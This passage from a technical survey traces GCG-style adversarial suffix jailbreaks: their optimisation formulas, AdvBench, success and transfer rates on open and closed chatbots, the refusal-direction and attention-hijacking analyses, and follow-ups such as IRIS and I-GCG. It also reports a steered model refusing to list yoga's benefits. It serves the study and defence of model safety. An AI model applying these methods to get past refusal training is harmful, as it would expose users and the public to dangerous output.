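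With 20 positions, the difference can be far larger. Suppose that at some point in the search only two positions have useful swaps, and that one in 20 of the shortlisted tokens there is useful. AutoPrompt picks one of these two positions in 10% of steps, and in the other 90% it has no useful swaps to test. GCG draws from all the shortlists, in which one swap in 200 is useful, so a batch of 512 contains at least one useful swap with a probability of $1-(199/200)^{512}$, or 92%. The advantage disappears if every position has equally good swaps, and is greatest when most of the suffix already works and only a few tokens still need to change.

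The batch size may have favoured GCG in this comparison. Zou and colleagues gave both methods a batch of 512 and a shortlist of 256 swaps per position. AutoPrompt considers only one position per step, so it could test at most 256 different swaps. Some of GCG's lead may come from testing more distinct swaps, although this too is a result of using all positions.

GCG gives every position the same chance of being changed, which discards some information about where a change would help. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) examined 1,000 steps of GCG and found that the suffixes with the lowest loss usually came from replacing a token whose own slope was positive, meaning that, by the straight-line estimate, the token was pushing the loss up. GCG, like AutoPrompt, leaves this slope out of its estimate, even though the slope differs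 between positions. Zou and colleagues expected that a version of ARCA that searched all positions would do better than GCG, but they chose the simpler method.

### One suffix for many requests

A suffix optimised for one request may fail on the next. To get a universal attack, Zou and colleagues optimise one suffix $p$ against several requests $x^{(1)},x^{(2)},\dots$ together, each with its own target prefix and its own loss $\mathcal L_j$. They add up the gradients to make the shortlists and add up the losses to choose the winner:

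$$\mathcal X_i=\text{Top-}k\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{m_c}\nabla_{e_{p_i}}\mathcal L_j\big(x^{(j)}\Vert p\big)\Big),\qquad p\leftarrow\underset{\tilde p}{\arg\min}\sum_{j=1}^{m_c}\mathcal L_j\big(x^{(j)}\Vert\tilde p\big).$$

The double bar joins the request to the suffix, $\tilde p$ runs over the 512 modified suffixes in the batch, and $m_c$ is the number of requests currently in use. For example, if there are two requests, one swap might lower the loss on the first by 2.0 but raise it on the second by 1.5, while another swap lowers both by 0.5. The first swap reduces the total loss by 0.5 and the second reduces it by 1.0, so the search picks the second swap.

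Zou and colleagues scale each gradient down to a length of at most 1 before adding them up. Otherwise a request with a very steep loss could fill the shortlists with tokens that suit only that request.

The search starts with a single request and adds the next one only when the suffix works on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues found that this gives better results than using all the requests from the beginning. A likely reason is that an arbitrary starting suffix works on none of the requests, so the gradients for 25 requests may point in different directions. Once a suffix works on one request, the search can adapt it to the next.

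Each step takes more computation as requests are added, because the model has to evaluate every modified suffix on every request. With 25 requests, a step takes 12,800 evaluations instead of 512. The same sums can also run over several models, as long as the models divide text into the same tokens. Zou and colleagues used this to make suffixes that transfer to other models.

Optimising a suffix on several requests and models may be less necessary than it seemed in 2023. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* later found that a GCG suffix can be universal even when the attacker optimised it on only one request and one model.

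### AdvBench

Existing test sets for attacks on language models covered tasks such as sentiment analysis, so Zou and colleagues built a new one, AdvBench. It has two parts of 500 items each.

The first part consists of harmful strings, such as threats, insults and false claims, which are 3 to 44 tokens long and average 16. The attacker may write the whole user message and has to make the model output a string exactly. The second part consists of requests for harmful help, which the paper calls harmful behaviours. The attacker can only add a suffix to the request, and any reasonable attempt by the model to comply counts as a success.

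Zou and colleagues wrote 100 of the strings and 50 of the requests by hand. They generated the rest by repeatedly showing five examples to a chat model without safety training and having it write ten more. This produced a lot of repetition. Mazeika and colleagues, including Zou and Wang, removed requests that meant the same thing and counted only 58 different behaviours among the 500. One of them also tried to answer 20 of the requests with Google, spending ten minutes on them, and succeeded for half. Many AdvBench answers would therefore give a malicious user little that a search engine does not.

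The two parts' scores also differ in reliability. An exact string either appears or it doesn't, so scoring it requires no judgement. For the requests, the paper says that scoring may involve human judgement. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which says it followed Zou and colleagues' procedure, checked replies against a list of about 30 refusal phrases. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!", so a compliant answer that mentions the law could count as a failed attack. Reply length also matters, because a longer reply has more chances to include a listed phrase. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of generated tokens could change the measured success rate by up to 30%.

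### Results on two open models

Zou and colleagues attacked Vicuna-7B and Llama 2-7B-Chat with GCG and three earlier methods. Each method had 20 adjustable tokens and 500 steps. For the first two columns, they optimised a separate input for each of 100 strings or requests. For the last two, they optimised one suffix on 25 requests, then tested it on 100 others.

| Model and method | Exact string | Own suffix for each request | One suffix, 25 training requests | Same suffix, 100 new requests |
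|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna, PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| Vicuna, AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna, GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 2, GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2, PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama 2, AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama 2, GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

The paper's table gives 57% for GCG's exact strings on Llama 2, while one passage in the text gives 55%.

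The exact-string results are the strongest evidence that GCG is a better search, because scoring an exact match requires no judgement. They also magnify small differences in per-token accuracy. If each of 16 tokens is right with probability 0.917, independently of the others, the whole string is right 25% of the time. With a per-token probability of 0.992, it is right 88% of the time. AutoPrompt was therefore probably closer to success on many strings than its 25% suggests. The average losses on Vicuna are consistent with this, at 0.5 for AutoPrompt and 0.1 for GCG, compared with 2.3 for PEZ and 2.9 for GBDA.

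However, getting a model to output a nasty sentence is not always a serious failure. *Claudini* points out that when the attacker controls more tokens than the target contains, some version of "repeat the following" can produce the target. AdvBench's strings average 16 tokens and the attacker had 20, so this method was available for many of them. The result shows how precisely an attacker can steer the model, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model will help with something dangerous.

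The results for requests are closer to what a malicious user would want. On Llama 2, one GCG suffix worked on 84% of the new requests, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt. When GCG optimised a separate suffix for each request, it succeeded only 56% of the time on the same model, which is odd because a single suffix for all requests ought to be harder to find. The paper describes the 56% result as success on "a vast majority of instances". The universal search used far more evaluations per step, and summing over 25 requests may average out some of the noise in the gradient. But the 84% also comes from a single optimised suffix, and GCG's results vary from run to run, so it may just have been a good one.

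Because AdvBench is repetitive, "new requests" also overstates how different the test requests were from the training requests. If its 58 behaviours were equally common and the 25 training requests were chosen at random, the training requests would cover about a third of the behaviours, so about a third of the test requests would be rewordings of training requests. With some behaviours more common than others, the overlap would be larger.

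Mazeika and colleagues later repeated the comparison, using the same trained classifier to judge all methods and fixing the length of replies. The table gives their results on 200 requests modelled on AdvBench and a similar collection, with a separate search for each request. They used a newer version of Vicuna, built on Llama 2.

| Model | No attack | GBDA | PEZ | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
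| Vicuna-7B | 21.5% | 16.3% | 18.2% | 75.5% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 34.5% |

The methods ranked in the same order as in the original paper, but their success rates were well below those reported there. GCG succeeded about twice as often as AutoPrompt on Llama 2. On Vicuna, GBDA and PEZ did slightly worse than sending the request with no attack at all. The results also removed the puzzle about universal suffixes, since optimising one suffix for many requests on Llama 2 succeeded 20.0% of the time, less than the 34.5% for separate searches. The 84% therefore shows that a very effective universal suffix exists for Llama 2, but an attacker shouldn't expect that rate from GCG.

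GCG's failures are harder to interpret than its successes, because a working suffix may exist even where GCG found none, as in its failed attempts on Llama 2. Carlini and colleagues had asked that any new attack pass their test with known solutions before anyone relied on it, but Zou and colleagues report no result on that test.

The suffixes look mostly like gibberish, but some contain readable phrases. Zou and colleagues describe one that included an instruction to restate the first sentence and put "Sure" next to it, which is roughly what the loss rewards. The search had started from an arbitrary string and did not select for readable text. They had the impression that suffixes optimised on several requests and models were more likely to contain such phrases, though other suffixes showed little structure.

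### Why it worked when earlier attempts had not

Zou and colleagues were puzzled that such a simple method had not succeeded before. They suggest that earlier researchers had worked on easier problems, mostly fooling text classifiers, where the altered text had to keep its meaning, and may have kept avoiding meaningless text out of habit. The restriction is unnecessary for a chat model, because no string of tokens should make it produce harmful content. Zou and colleagues also say that the goal of eliciting harmful content made sense only once language models were powerful enough to have something worth extracting.

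This probably explains why few people had tried, but it does not explain why their attempts failed. He and Glass, Wallace and colleagues, and Jones and colleagues had all accepted meaningless text in some of their attacks. Carlini and colleagues had done the same in June, and ARCA still rarely broke Vicuna, even though they gave it more tokens than GCG used.

Zou and colleagues gave the earlier methods the same objective as GCG, so the July results help show what had changed. The exact-string test gives the clearest comparison of the optimisers, because AutoPrompt and GCG used the same loss, models and number of forward evaluations. Considering token replacements at all positions at each step, instead of just one, raised success from 25% to 88% on Vicuna and from 3% to 57% on Llama 2.

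The better optimiser hardly mattered for requests to Vicuna, though. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, reached 95% with a separate suffix for each request and 98% on new requests with a universal one. Carlini and colleagues had left its close relatives out of their June test because they considered ARCA stronger than all of them. They would have expected AutoPrompt to do worse than ARCA too, but it broke the model that ARCA had barely affected a month earlier.

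Much of that jump must come from the task. In June, the attack had to make Vicuna produce a particular toxic phrase in the middle of a harmless conversation. In July, the request asked for the harmful content, and the target was the opening a helpful assistant would give. A model without special training against it is likely to answer "Tell me how the film ends" with "Sure, here is how the film ends", so the suffix only had to weaken that training. Carlini and colleagues had already optimised for the first words of a reply, but they chose words that fitted the conversation badly.

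Zou and colleagues did not test ARCA with the new target, which leaves a gap in the comparison. Mazeika and colleagues also left it out, after finding that its published code gave poor results on targets longer than a few tokens. That would be a serious handicap with a target prefix, which has to repeat the whole request. ARCA might have done well on Vicuna with more engineering.

Vicuna was also easy to attack. In Mazeika and colleagues' test, its newer version complied with more than a fifth of the harmful requests without any attack, while Llama 2 complied with none. On harmful requests, the optimiser made a clear difference for Llama 2, where GCG's universal suffix succeeded 84% of the time and AutoPrompt's 35%. So the new optimisation target was nearly enough to break a model with weak safety training, while a more heavily trained model also required a better search.

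Timing also mattered. A gradient-based attack requires a model with public weights, and there has to be refusal training for it to overcome. ARCA's developers used GPT-2, which had public weights but no refusal training. Vicuna came out in March 2023 and Llama 2 only in July, the same month as GCG. Before 2023, researchers outside the large companies had few models to try the attack on.

Zou and colleagues published the full method, including the code. They argue on their project page that the techniques were easy to implement and that any determined team would have found them, which is plausible given how close AutoPrompt had come. Before publishing, they informed the companies whose chatbots they had attacked, and they expected some of the printed suffixes to stop working soon. A company can quickly block a particular suffix, but anyone with an open model and some computing time can use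 GCG to make another.

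## Since July 2023: Transfer to other models, and what a suffix does inside a model

The companies behind the most widely used chatbots keep their models' weights secret, so Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and tried them on these closed models. Some of the closed models complied with a large share of harmful requests. Later studies found much weaker transfer to many other models. Researchers have since looked inside open models to learn what a suffix does and why a few suffixes work much more widely than the rest.

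### From Vicuna to ChatGPT

Zou and colleagues ran the universal version of GCG three times on 25 requests. Two runs used Vicuna-7B and the larger Vicuna-13B, and the third added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They kept the suffix with the lowest loss from each run and tested all three on 388 new requests from AdvBench. These are the success rates they published in July 2023:

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
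|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request plus an instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| At least one of these four works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

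In the last row, the attacker gets up to four tries per request. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different totals, such as 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The test for PaLM-2 is even looser, because Zou and colleagues drew eight replies for each input and counted a success if any was harmful. The GPT and Claude models gave one fixed reply per input.

Joining the three suffixes made the attack much more successful on GPT-3.5 but less successful on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the message and replied with a request for clarification. The low success rate on Claude 2 may be partly due to a filter in the chat interface that seemed to block some requests before they reached the model. Zou and colleagues got Claude 2 to comply in one case by first playing a word game that replaced key terms in the request, but this took human ingenuity as well as a suffix.

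More optimisation did not always help either. In the run with four source models, transfer improved during the first half of the 500 steps, while the loss was falling quickly, then got worse in the second half as the loss levelled off. Zou and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which the search starts to fit quirks of the source models that other models do not share. If so, choosing the suffix with the lowest loss, as they did, may have understated how well GCG suffixes can transfer.

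Zou and colleagues informed OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing their results. Many researchers took the results to mean that suffixes transfer easily between models, so an attacker with modest computing power could make one string to use against many chatbots.

### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) disputed this in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, where "trigger" means a suffix. The final version, retitled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that suffixes "are not consistently transferable". The original title is confusing because Zou and colleagues had used "universal" for a suffix that works on many requests, and Meade's group did not dispute that such suffixes exist. In their tests, suffixes that broke weakly trained models usually worked on new requests too, including requests on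 quite different subjects.

They used the same three combinations of source models as Zou and colleagues, made three suffixes with each, and tried them on 13 open models. Because some models comply with harmful requests even without a suffix, they measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful replies. Six of the models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had been safety-trained on preferences between replies. On all six, the average increase was close to zero, even though they tested the same 25 requests they had optimised the suffixes for. Results on the other models were mixed. For example, some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Koala-7B but not on OpenChat-3.5.

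Meade and colleagues also ran a replication with 500 steps, 388 new requests and the original scoring method. They got similar success rates to Zou and colleagues on Vicuna, Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, and still saw no transfer to Llama 2-7B-Chat, for which the original paper had reported no transfer figure. The shorter searches address a possible objection that their other suffixes were overfitted, since those searches averaged about 1,730 steps and Zou and colleagues had seen transfer decline within 500. The original measurements hold up, but they came from open models that were mostly easy to break.

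Optimising on the better-defended models did not solve the problem. Suffixes made on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa, partly because GCG often failed on the source model itself. Three suffixes optimised directly on Llama 2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average.

Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes for these models, not that none exist. It is also uncertain whether preference training is what protects a model. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on preferences, and it broke as quickly as a counterpart trained only to imitate good replies. They suggest that the model may have been too small, or have had too little training data, to benefit.

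### Did Vicuna's training on ChatGPT matter?

GPT-3.5 also had preference training, yet Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to it. They saw little transfer to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues had suggested why GPT-3.5 was vulnerable. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which made it a partial, distilled copy, and image attacks were known to transfer especially well between a network and its distilled copies. Zou and colleagues said the real test would be to make similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and see whether transfer to those models improved.

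Their one result of this kind was that suffixes optimised on LLaMA models trained on Claude's replies had a higher average success rate against a group of closed models than suffixes from other sources. If distillation were the reason, the improvement should appear on Claude in particular, and an average over several models cannot show that. These LLaMA models may have been good sources in general.

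Distillation also leaves much of the July 2023 table unexplained. Vicuna was not distilled from PaLM-2, but suffixes made on Vicuna still worked on almost a third of requests to PaLM-2. On Claude 1, the success rate rose from 2.6% to 37.6% with the suffix that was also optimised on Guanaco, though with so few suffixes this could be luck. Suffixes can also break GPT-3.5 without being made on a model distilled from ChatGPT. According to the 2024 abstract of *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, one of 50 suffixes made on Llama 2, which Meta trained with its own human feedback, worked on 50% of requests to GPT-3.5.

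In a further experiment, Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 on replies from Llama 2-7B-Chat. The resulting copy refused harmful requests without a suffix almost as reliably as the original. After 100 steps of GCG, suffixes had raised the rate of harmful replies by at least 40 percentage points for the copy but not at all for the original. The training had reproduced the original's refusals but not its resistance to attack, so a suffix that works on the copy may depend on a weakness the original does not have. Distillation probably helped the transfer to GPT-3.5, but nobody has shown how much.

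### One request can be enough

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, the full version of the 2024 work, measured how far suffixes reach when the attacker makes them with only one request and one model. They took 50 AdvBench requests $q_1,\dots,q_{50}$, optimised one suffix $x_i$ for each, and then tried every suffix on every request. With $J(q,x)=1$ if the judge calls the reply harmful and 0 otherwise, they compared

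$$\text{own suffix}=\frac1{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}J(q_i,x_i),\qquad \text{best suffix}=\max_j\ \frac1{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}J(q_i,x_j).$$

On Llama 2, suffixes optimised for each request worked 34% of the time, while the best single suffix worked on 88% of the requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%. Even a random suffix optimised for another request worked better on average than the one optimised for the request itself.

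A perfect search could not produce this result, because the suffix it found for a request would always work at least as well on that request as any other suffix. Huang and colleagues therefore conclude that GCG stops far from the optimum and that its results vary a lot by chance. When they restarted it with ten random seeds, the reach of the suffixes changed considerably. Across those restarts, some requests still produced wide-reaching suffixes more often than others, so chance does not explain all of the variation. They also suspect that the loss itself is poorly suited to the task.

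The best suffixes also transferred well to some other models, reaching 82% to 94% on two versions of Mistral and a newer Vicuna. Transfer to Llama 2 and Llama 3 remained low, consistent with what Meade and colleagues had found.

The two studies seem to contradict each other mainly because one averaged over three suffixes and the other picked the best of 50. Huang and colleagues put the share of widely effective suffixes below 10%. If it is 5%, the probability of getting at least one such suffix is $1-0.95^3$, or 14%, in three runs and 92% in 50. A researcher who makes three suffixes will therefore usually conclude that they don't transfer, even though an attacker who makes 50 will probably find one that does.

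A larger sample supports this finding. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Since most suffixes work on only a small share of other requests and a few work on a much larger share, Huang and colleagues go too far in calling GCG suffixes "inherently" universal.

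### A direction that governs refusal

To explain what those few suffixes have in common, researchers looked at the model's activations. Each token in a text has a list of numbers, called its activations, which starts as the token's embedding and changes at every layer of the model. Each list can be treated as a point in space, so researchers can look for the direction from the points for harmless requests to the points for harmful ones.

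Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each layer and each template token (the fixed markers between the user's message and the reply), they subtracted the average activation for the harmless instructions from the average for the harmful ones. They kept the difference $r$ that controlled refusal best on separate examples.

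If $\hat r$ is the same direction scaled to length 1, they could remove it from an activation $x$ by computing

$$x'=x-\hat r\,(\hat r^\top x).$$

For example, let $\hat r=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $x=(5,\,5)$. The dot product of $x$ with $\hat r$ is 7, so $x'=(5-4.2,\ 5-5.6)=(0.8,\,-0.6)$. The dot product of $x'$ with $\hat r$ is 0, and the part of the activation perpendicular to $\hat r$ is unchanged.

When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction $r$ at every layer and token, the models stopped refusing most of a set of 100 harmful requests. When they instead added $r$ to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". These are causal tests, since the experimenters changed one thing inside the model and saw its behaviour change.

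They do not show that the direction is the only thing behind refusal. In another test with the direction removed, Llama 2-7B complied with 79.9% of requests when it had no system prompt, but with only 22.6% when it had its default one. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt evidently kept these models refusing. Qwen models showed no such gap.

Later studies found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing unsafe requests and declining tasks beyond the model's abilities, and found a distinct direction for each. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm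 from one for refusing. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

Arditi and colleagues also did a preliminary analysis of adversarial suffixes and report that the suffixes suppress the refusal direction as information passes from token to token. Their causal tests changed the direction rather than the suffix, so the tests don't explain how a string of gibberish could have this effect.

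### How a suffix captures attention

An early guess was that text that looks like gibberish to people is meaningful to the model. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that the embeddings of triggers for GPT-2 lie close to those of the text they were optimised to produce, and to those of other text with a similar meaning. The model may therefore respond to a trigger as if it had read that text. This evidence is correlational, however, and Khashabi and colleagues had already shown that an optimised prompt can lie close to a text but have a quite different effect on the model.

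Ben-Tov and colleagues tested a more specific mechanism by interfering with attention, the part of each layer in which a token takes in information from earlier tokens. In each of 1,000 successful GCG attacks, they blocked one group of later tokens from taking in information from the suffix. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked the template tokens just before the reply, but attacks failed only occasionally when they instead blocked the opening words of the reply. GCG suffixes therefore work mainly through those template tokens, which Carlini and colleagues had seen as an obstacle.

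Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether the suffix uses these tokens only to make the model start with "Sure", which is all that GCG's loss rewards. They wrote the compliant opening into the reply themselves and cut the connection again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed, so the suffix must also help to keep the model complying after it has agreed.

They then ran the test in reverse on 300 pairs of attacks, each with one successful and one failed attack on the same request. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. Together, the two causal experiments show that the flow from the suffix to these few tokens is necessary for almost all the attacks tested and usually sufficient.

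To measure how strongly a suffix dominates this flow, let $Y_i$ be what token $i$ contributes to the last template token through attention in some layer, and let $Y$ be the sum over all tokens. The suffix's share is

$$D_{\text{suffix}}=\frac{\big(\sum_{i\in\text{suffix}}Y_i\big)^{\!\top}Y}{\|Y\|^2}.$$

If the suffix contributes $(3,\,1)$ and everything else contributes $(1,\,-1)$, then $Y=(4,\,0)$ and the suffix has a share of 12/16, or 75%. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the share of other text added after a request, including hand-written demands to comply, while the request itself contributed very little. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. Hand-written jailbreaks can work with less of it, so hijacking explains GCG suffixes better than it explains jailbreaks in general.

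Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to hijack more strongly. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest. This part of the evidence is correlational, and the correlation is moderate, so other properties of a suffix must matter as well. But the pattern also held among refused attempts alone, so it is not just a by-product of successful attacks.

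Ben-Tov and colleagues ran two further experiments that changed the amount of hijacking. In one, they added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the template tokens to the suffix. In the other, they left existing attacks unchanged but scaled the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text down to a tenth of their size. They chose these attacks so that about 60% succeeded before the scaling.

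| Model | Requests broken by an average GCG suffix | The same with the attention term | Attacks that worked after damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 16.3% |

Damping is the better-controlled experiment because the prompts stay the same. The attention term makes the search find different suffixes, which may differ from the usual ones in more than their effect on attention. Damping lowered scores on two tests of general ability by about 2 percentage points or less.

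Hijacking and the refusal direction may describe the same process. If the template tokens take in almost no information from the harmful request, the refusal direction is unlikely to build up there. This would also fit the finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model can detect harm at the request's tokens and still not refuse at the tokens after them. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the size of a suffix's contribution but not its direction, so the link is plausible but unproven.

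### Optimising against refusal itself

If successful suffixes work by switching off refusal, an attacker could make that the goal of the search. Huang and colleagues did so in an attack called IRIS, which minimises

$$-(1-\beta)\log p(y\mid q\Vert x)+\beta\sum_{h}(\hat r^\top h)^2.$$

The first term is GCG's usual loss for request $q$, suffix $x$ and target $y$. The second penalises any component of the last input token's activations $h$ along the refusal direction, across all layers, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. For the target, they replaced the stock "Sure, here is" with the reply the model gives when they remove its refusal direction.

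On Llama 3, this raised the success rate from 2% to 58%. The rate reached 50% even with the stock target, so most of the gain came from the refusal term. The same suffixes also transferred better. The next table shows how often a single string made on Llama 3 worked on 50 new requests, as published in April 2025. AutoDAN-Liu starts from a jailbreak written by a person and improves it by trial and error.

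| Closed model | GCG | GCG with refusal term | AutoDAN-Liu | AutoDAN-Liu with refusal term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 86% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 30% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% | 22% | 60% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 22% | 56% | 76% |

The refusal term helped in every row, even though Huang and colleagues computed the direction only on Llama 3. This suggests that the closed models handle refusal similarly enough for the same strings to disrupt it. But the 76% on GPT-4o comes more from the hand-written starting point, which gave 56% without the refusal term. A suffix found from scratch reached 22%.

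Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, dropped the target reply and optimised suffixes for Llama 2-7B-Chat against the refusal direction alone. Some versions penalised the direction at a single layer and token, others across a whole layer or the entire model. They optimised each suffix in the table for 200 steps. The columns show results measured with a list of refusal phrases and two trained classifiers.

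| Attack on Llama 2-7B-Chat | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG suffix | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix against the direction at one layer and token | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Suffix against the direction everywhere | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed inside the model | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The suffixes work almost as well as removing the refusal direction outright when success is measured by the absence of refusal phrases, but they rarely produce harmful replies. The phrase list is unreliable here, since it counts 39% of the replies to unaltered requests as successes. Penalising the direction everywhere does better by the phrase list, and Cakar and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is spread across the model. However, the other version does better by the HarmBench classifier, and both of those scores are too low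 to settle the question.

The experiment is more useful as a warning about what the search optimises for, since this loss does not reward an answer. IRIS kept the target reply in its loss and got much better results, though on a different model and with a different judge.

### Closed models in 2025 and 2026

In the most recent results, plain GCG suffixes work far less well on closed models than they did in July 2023. These results come from Huang and colleagues and from the 2026 revision of *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), which mainly aims to make the search more efficient. All the studies in the table let the attacker try several suffixes on each request.

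| Published | Suffixes made on | Suffixes per request | Closed model | GCG result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Vicuna and Guanaco | 4 | GPT-3.5 | 86.6% |
| July 2023 | Vicuna and Guanaco | 4 | GPT-4 | 46.9% |
| April 2025 | Llama 3 | 50 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% |
| April 2025 | Llama 3 | 50 | GPT-4o | 2% |
| April 2025 | Llama 3 | 50 | o3-mini | 0% |
| 2026 | Qwen3.5-4B | 10 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.0% |
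| 2026 | Qwen3.5-4B | 10 | Gemini 3 Flash | 4.1% |
| 2026 | Qwen3.5-4B | 10 | GPT-5 mini | 0.0% |

The 2026 figures are average harmfulness scores from two language-model judges, on a scale from 0% to 100%. A score of 16% could mean that about one in six replies was fully harmful, or that a larger share was partly harmful. Li and colleagues give no scores for the same requests without a suffix, so some of that 16% may not be due to the attack. Their improved search did slightly better than GCG on all three models, scoring 21.5% on Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and 0.6% on GPT-5 mini.

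Better-defended models are only one possible reason for the decline. The 2023 suffixes were optimised on many requests and several models at once, while the later ones were optimised on a single request and a single model. The 2025 figures also come from a source model that GCG could barely break. A weak attack on the source model can't explain the 2026 results, because GCG scored 77.9% on its source model, Qwen3.5-4B, yet its suffixes mostly failed on other models.

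Reasoning before the reply may be part of the explanation. When Li and colleagues let Qwen3.5-4B reason before answering, GCG's score on it fell from 77.9% to 30.5%, even though they had adapted the target to the new format. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue instead that gradient-based jailbreaks transfer poorly because the optimisation imposes superfluous constraints. If so, a better-chosen goal could recover some of the lost transfer.

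## Since August 2023: Follow-up attacks that use gradients

Yang and colleagues were among many researchers who changed one part of GCG and measured the effect. *Claudini* reports that more than 30 methods descend from GCG. Of the 33 methods in its library, 27 came after GCG, 17 of them in 2024, and most still use gradients.

### Why one attack had so many successors

The most common complaint about GCG was that it was slow. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) reports that such attacks typically need more than 100,000 runs of the model. That is too many for large measurement studies and for adversarial training, which needs a constant supply of new attacks. *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG can take up to an hour on a difficult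 request.

The papers seldom cite public code as a motive, but their comparisons depend on it. Li and colleagues left two rival attacks out of their tests on Qwen3.5-4B because they could not get the published code to work with the newer model. Researchers also needed models with public weights, and many were available. The five that Li and colleagues attacked were released between July 2023 and February 2026.

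Shared benchmarks reduced the work further. Hu and colleagues note that earlier papers had used different requests, reply lengths and judges, so nobody could compare their success rates. HarmBench had rerun the main attacks under one set of rules, so Hu and colleagues needed to run only their own method under those rules and could copy the other scores. A new attack then counted as an improvement if it had a higher success rate, or the same rate in less time.

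Reported success rates still vary a great deal between papers. On Llama 2-7B-Chat, GCG's success rate is 34.5% in HarmBench, 53.8% in Hu and colleagues' tests and 65.5% in Li and colleagues' tests. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (Chacko, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) reports only 10% under the stricter of its two thresholds. These differences are larger than most of the improvements that the follow-up papers report, so comparisons within one paper are much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

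### Changing several tokens at once

GCG tests hundreds of swaps per step and keeps one, even if several others would also have helped. I-GCG, from *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024), tries to combine several helpful swaps in one step. It ranks the tested suffixes by their true loss and takes the few with the lowest. It then applies their swaps to the current suffix one after another, which gives a suffix with one swap, another with two, and so on. It measures the loss of each of these combinations and keeps the one with the lowest.

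Suppose the loss is 3.0, and three swaps at different positions would each lower it to 2.6. If their effects add up, I-GCG can make all three swaps in one step and lower the loss to 1.8. But a token that helps in one context can hurt in another, so the effects may not add up, and I-GCG also has to measure the loss for combinations of swaps.

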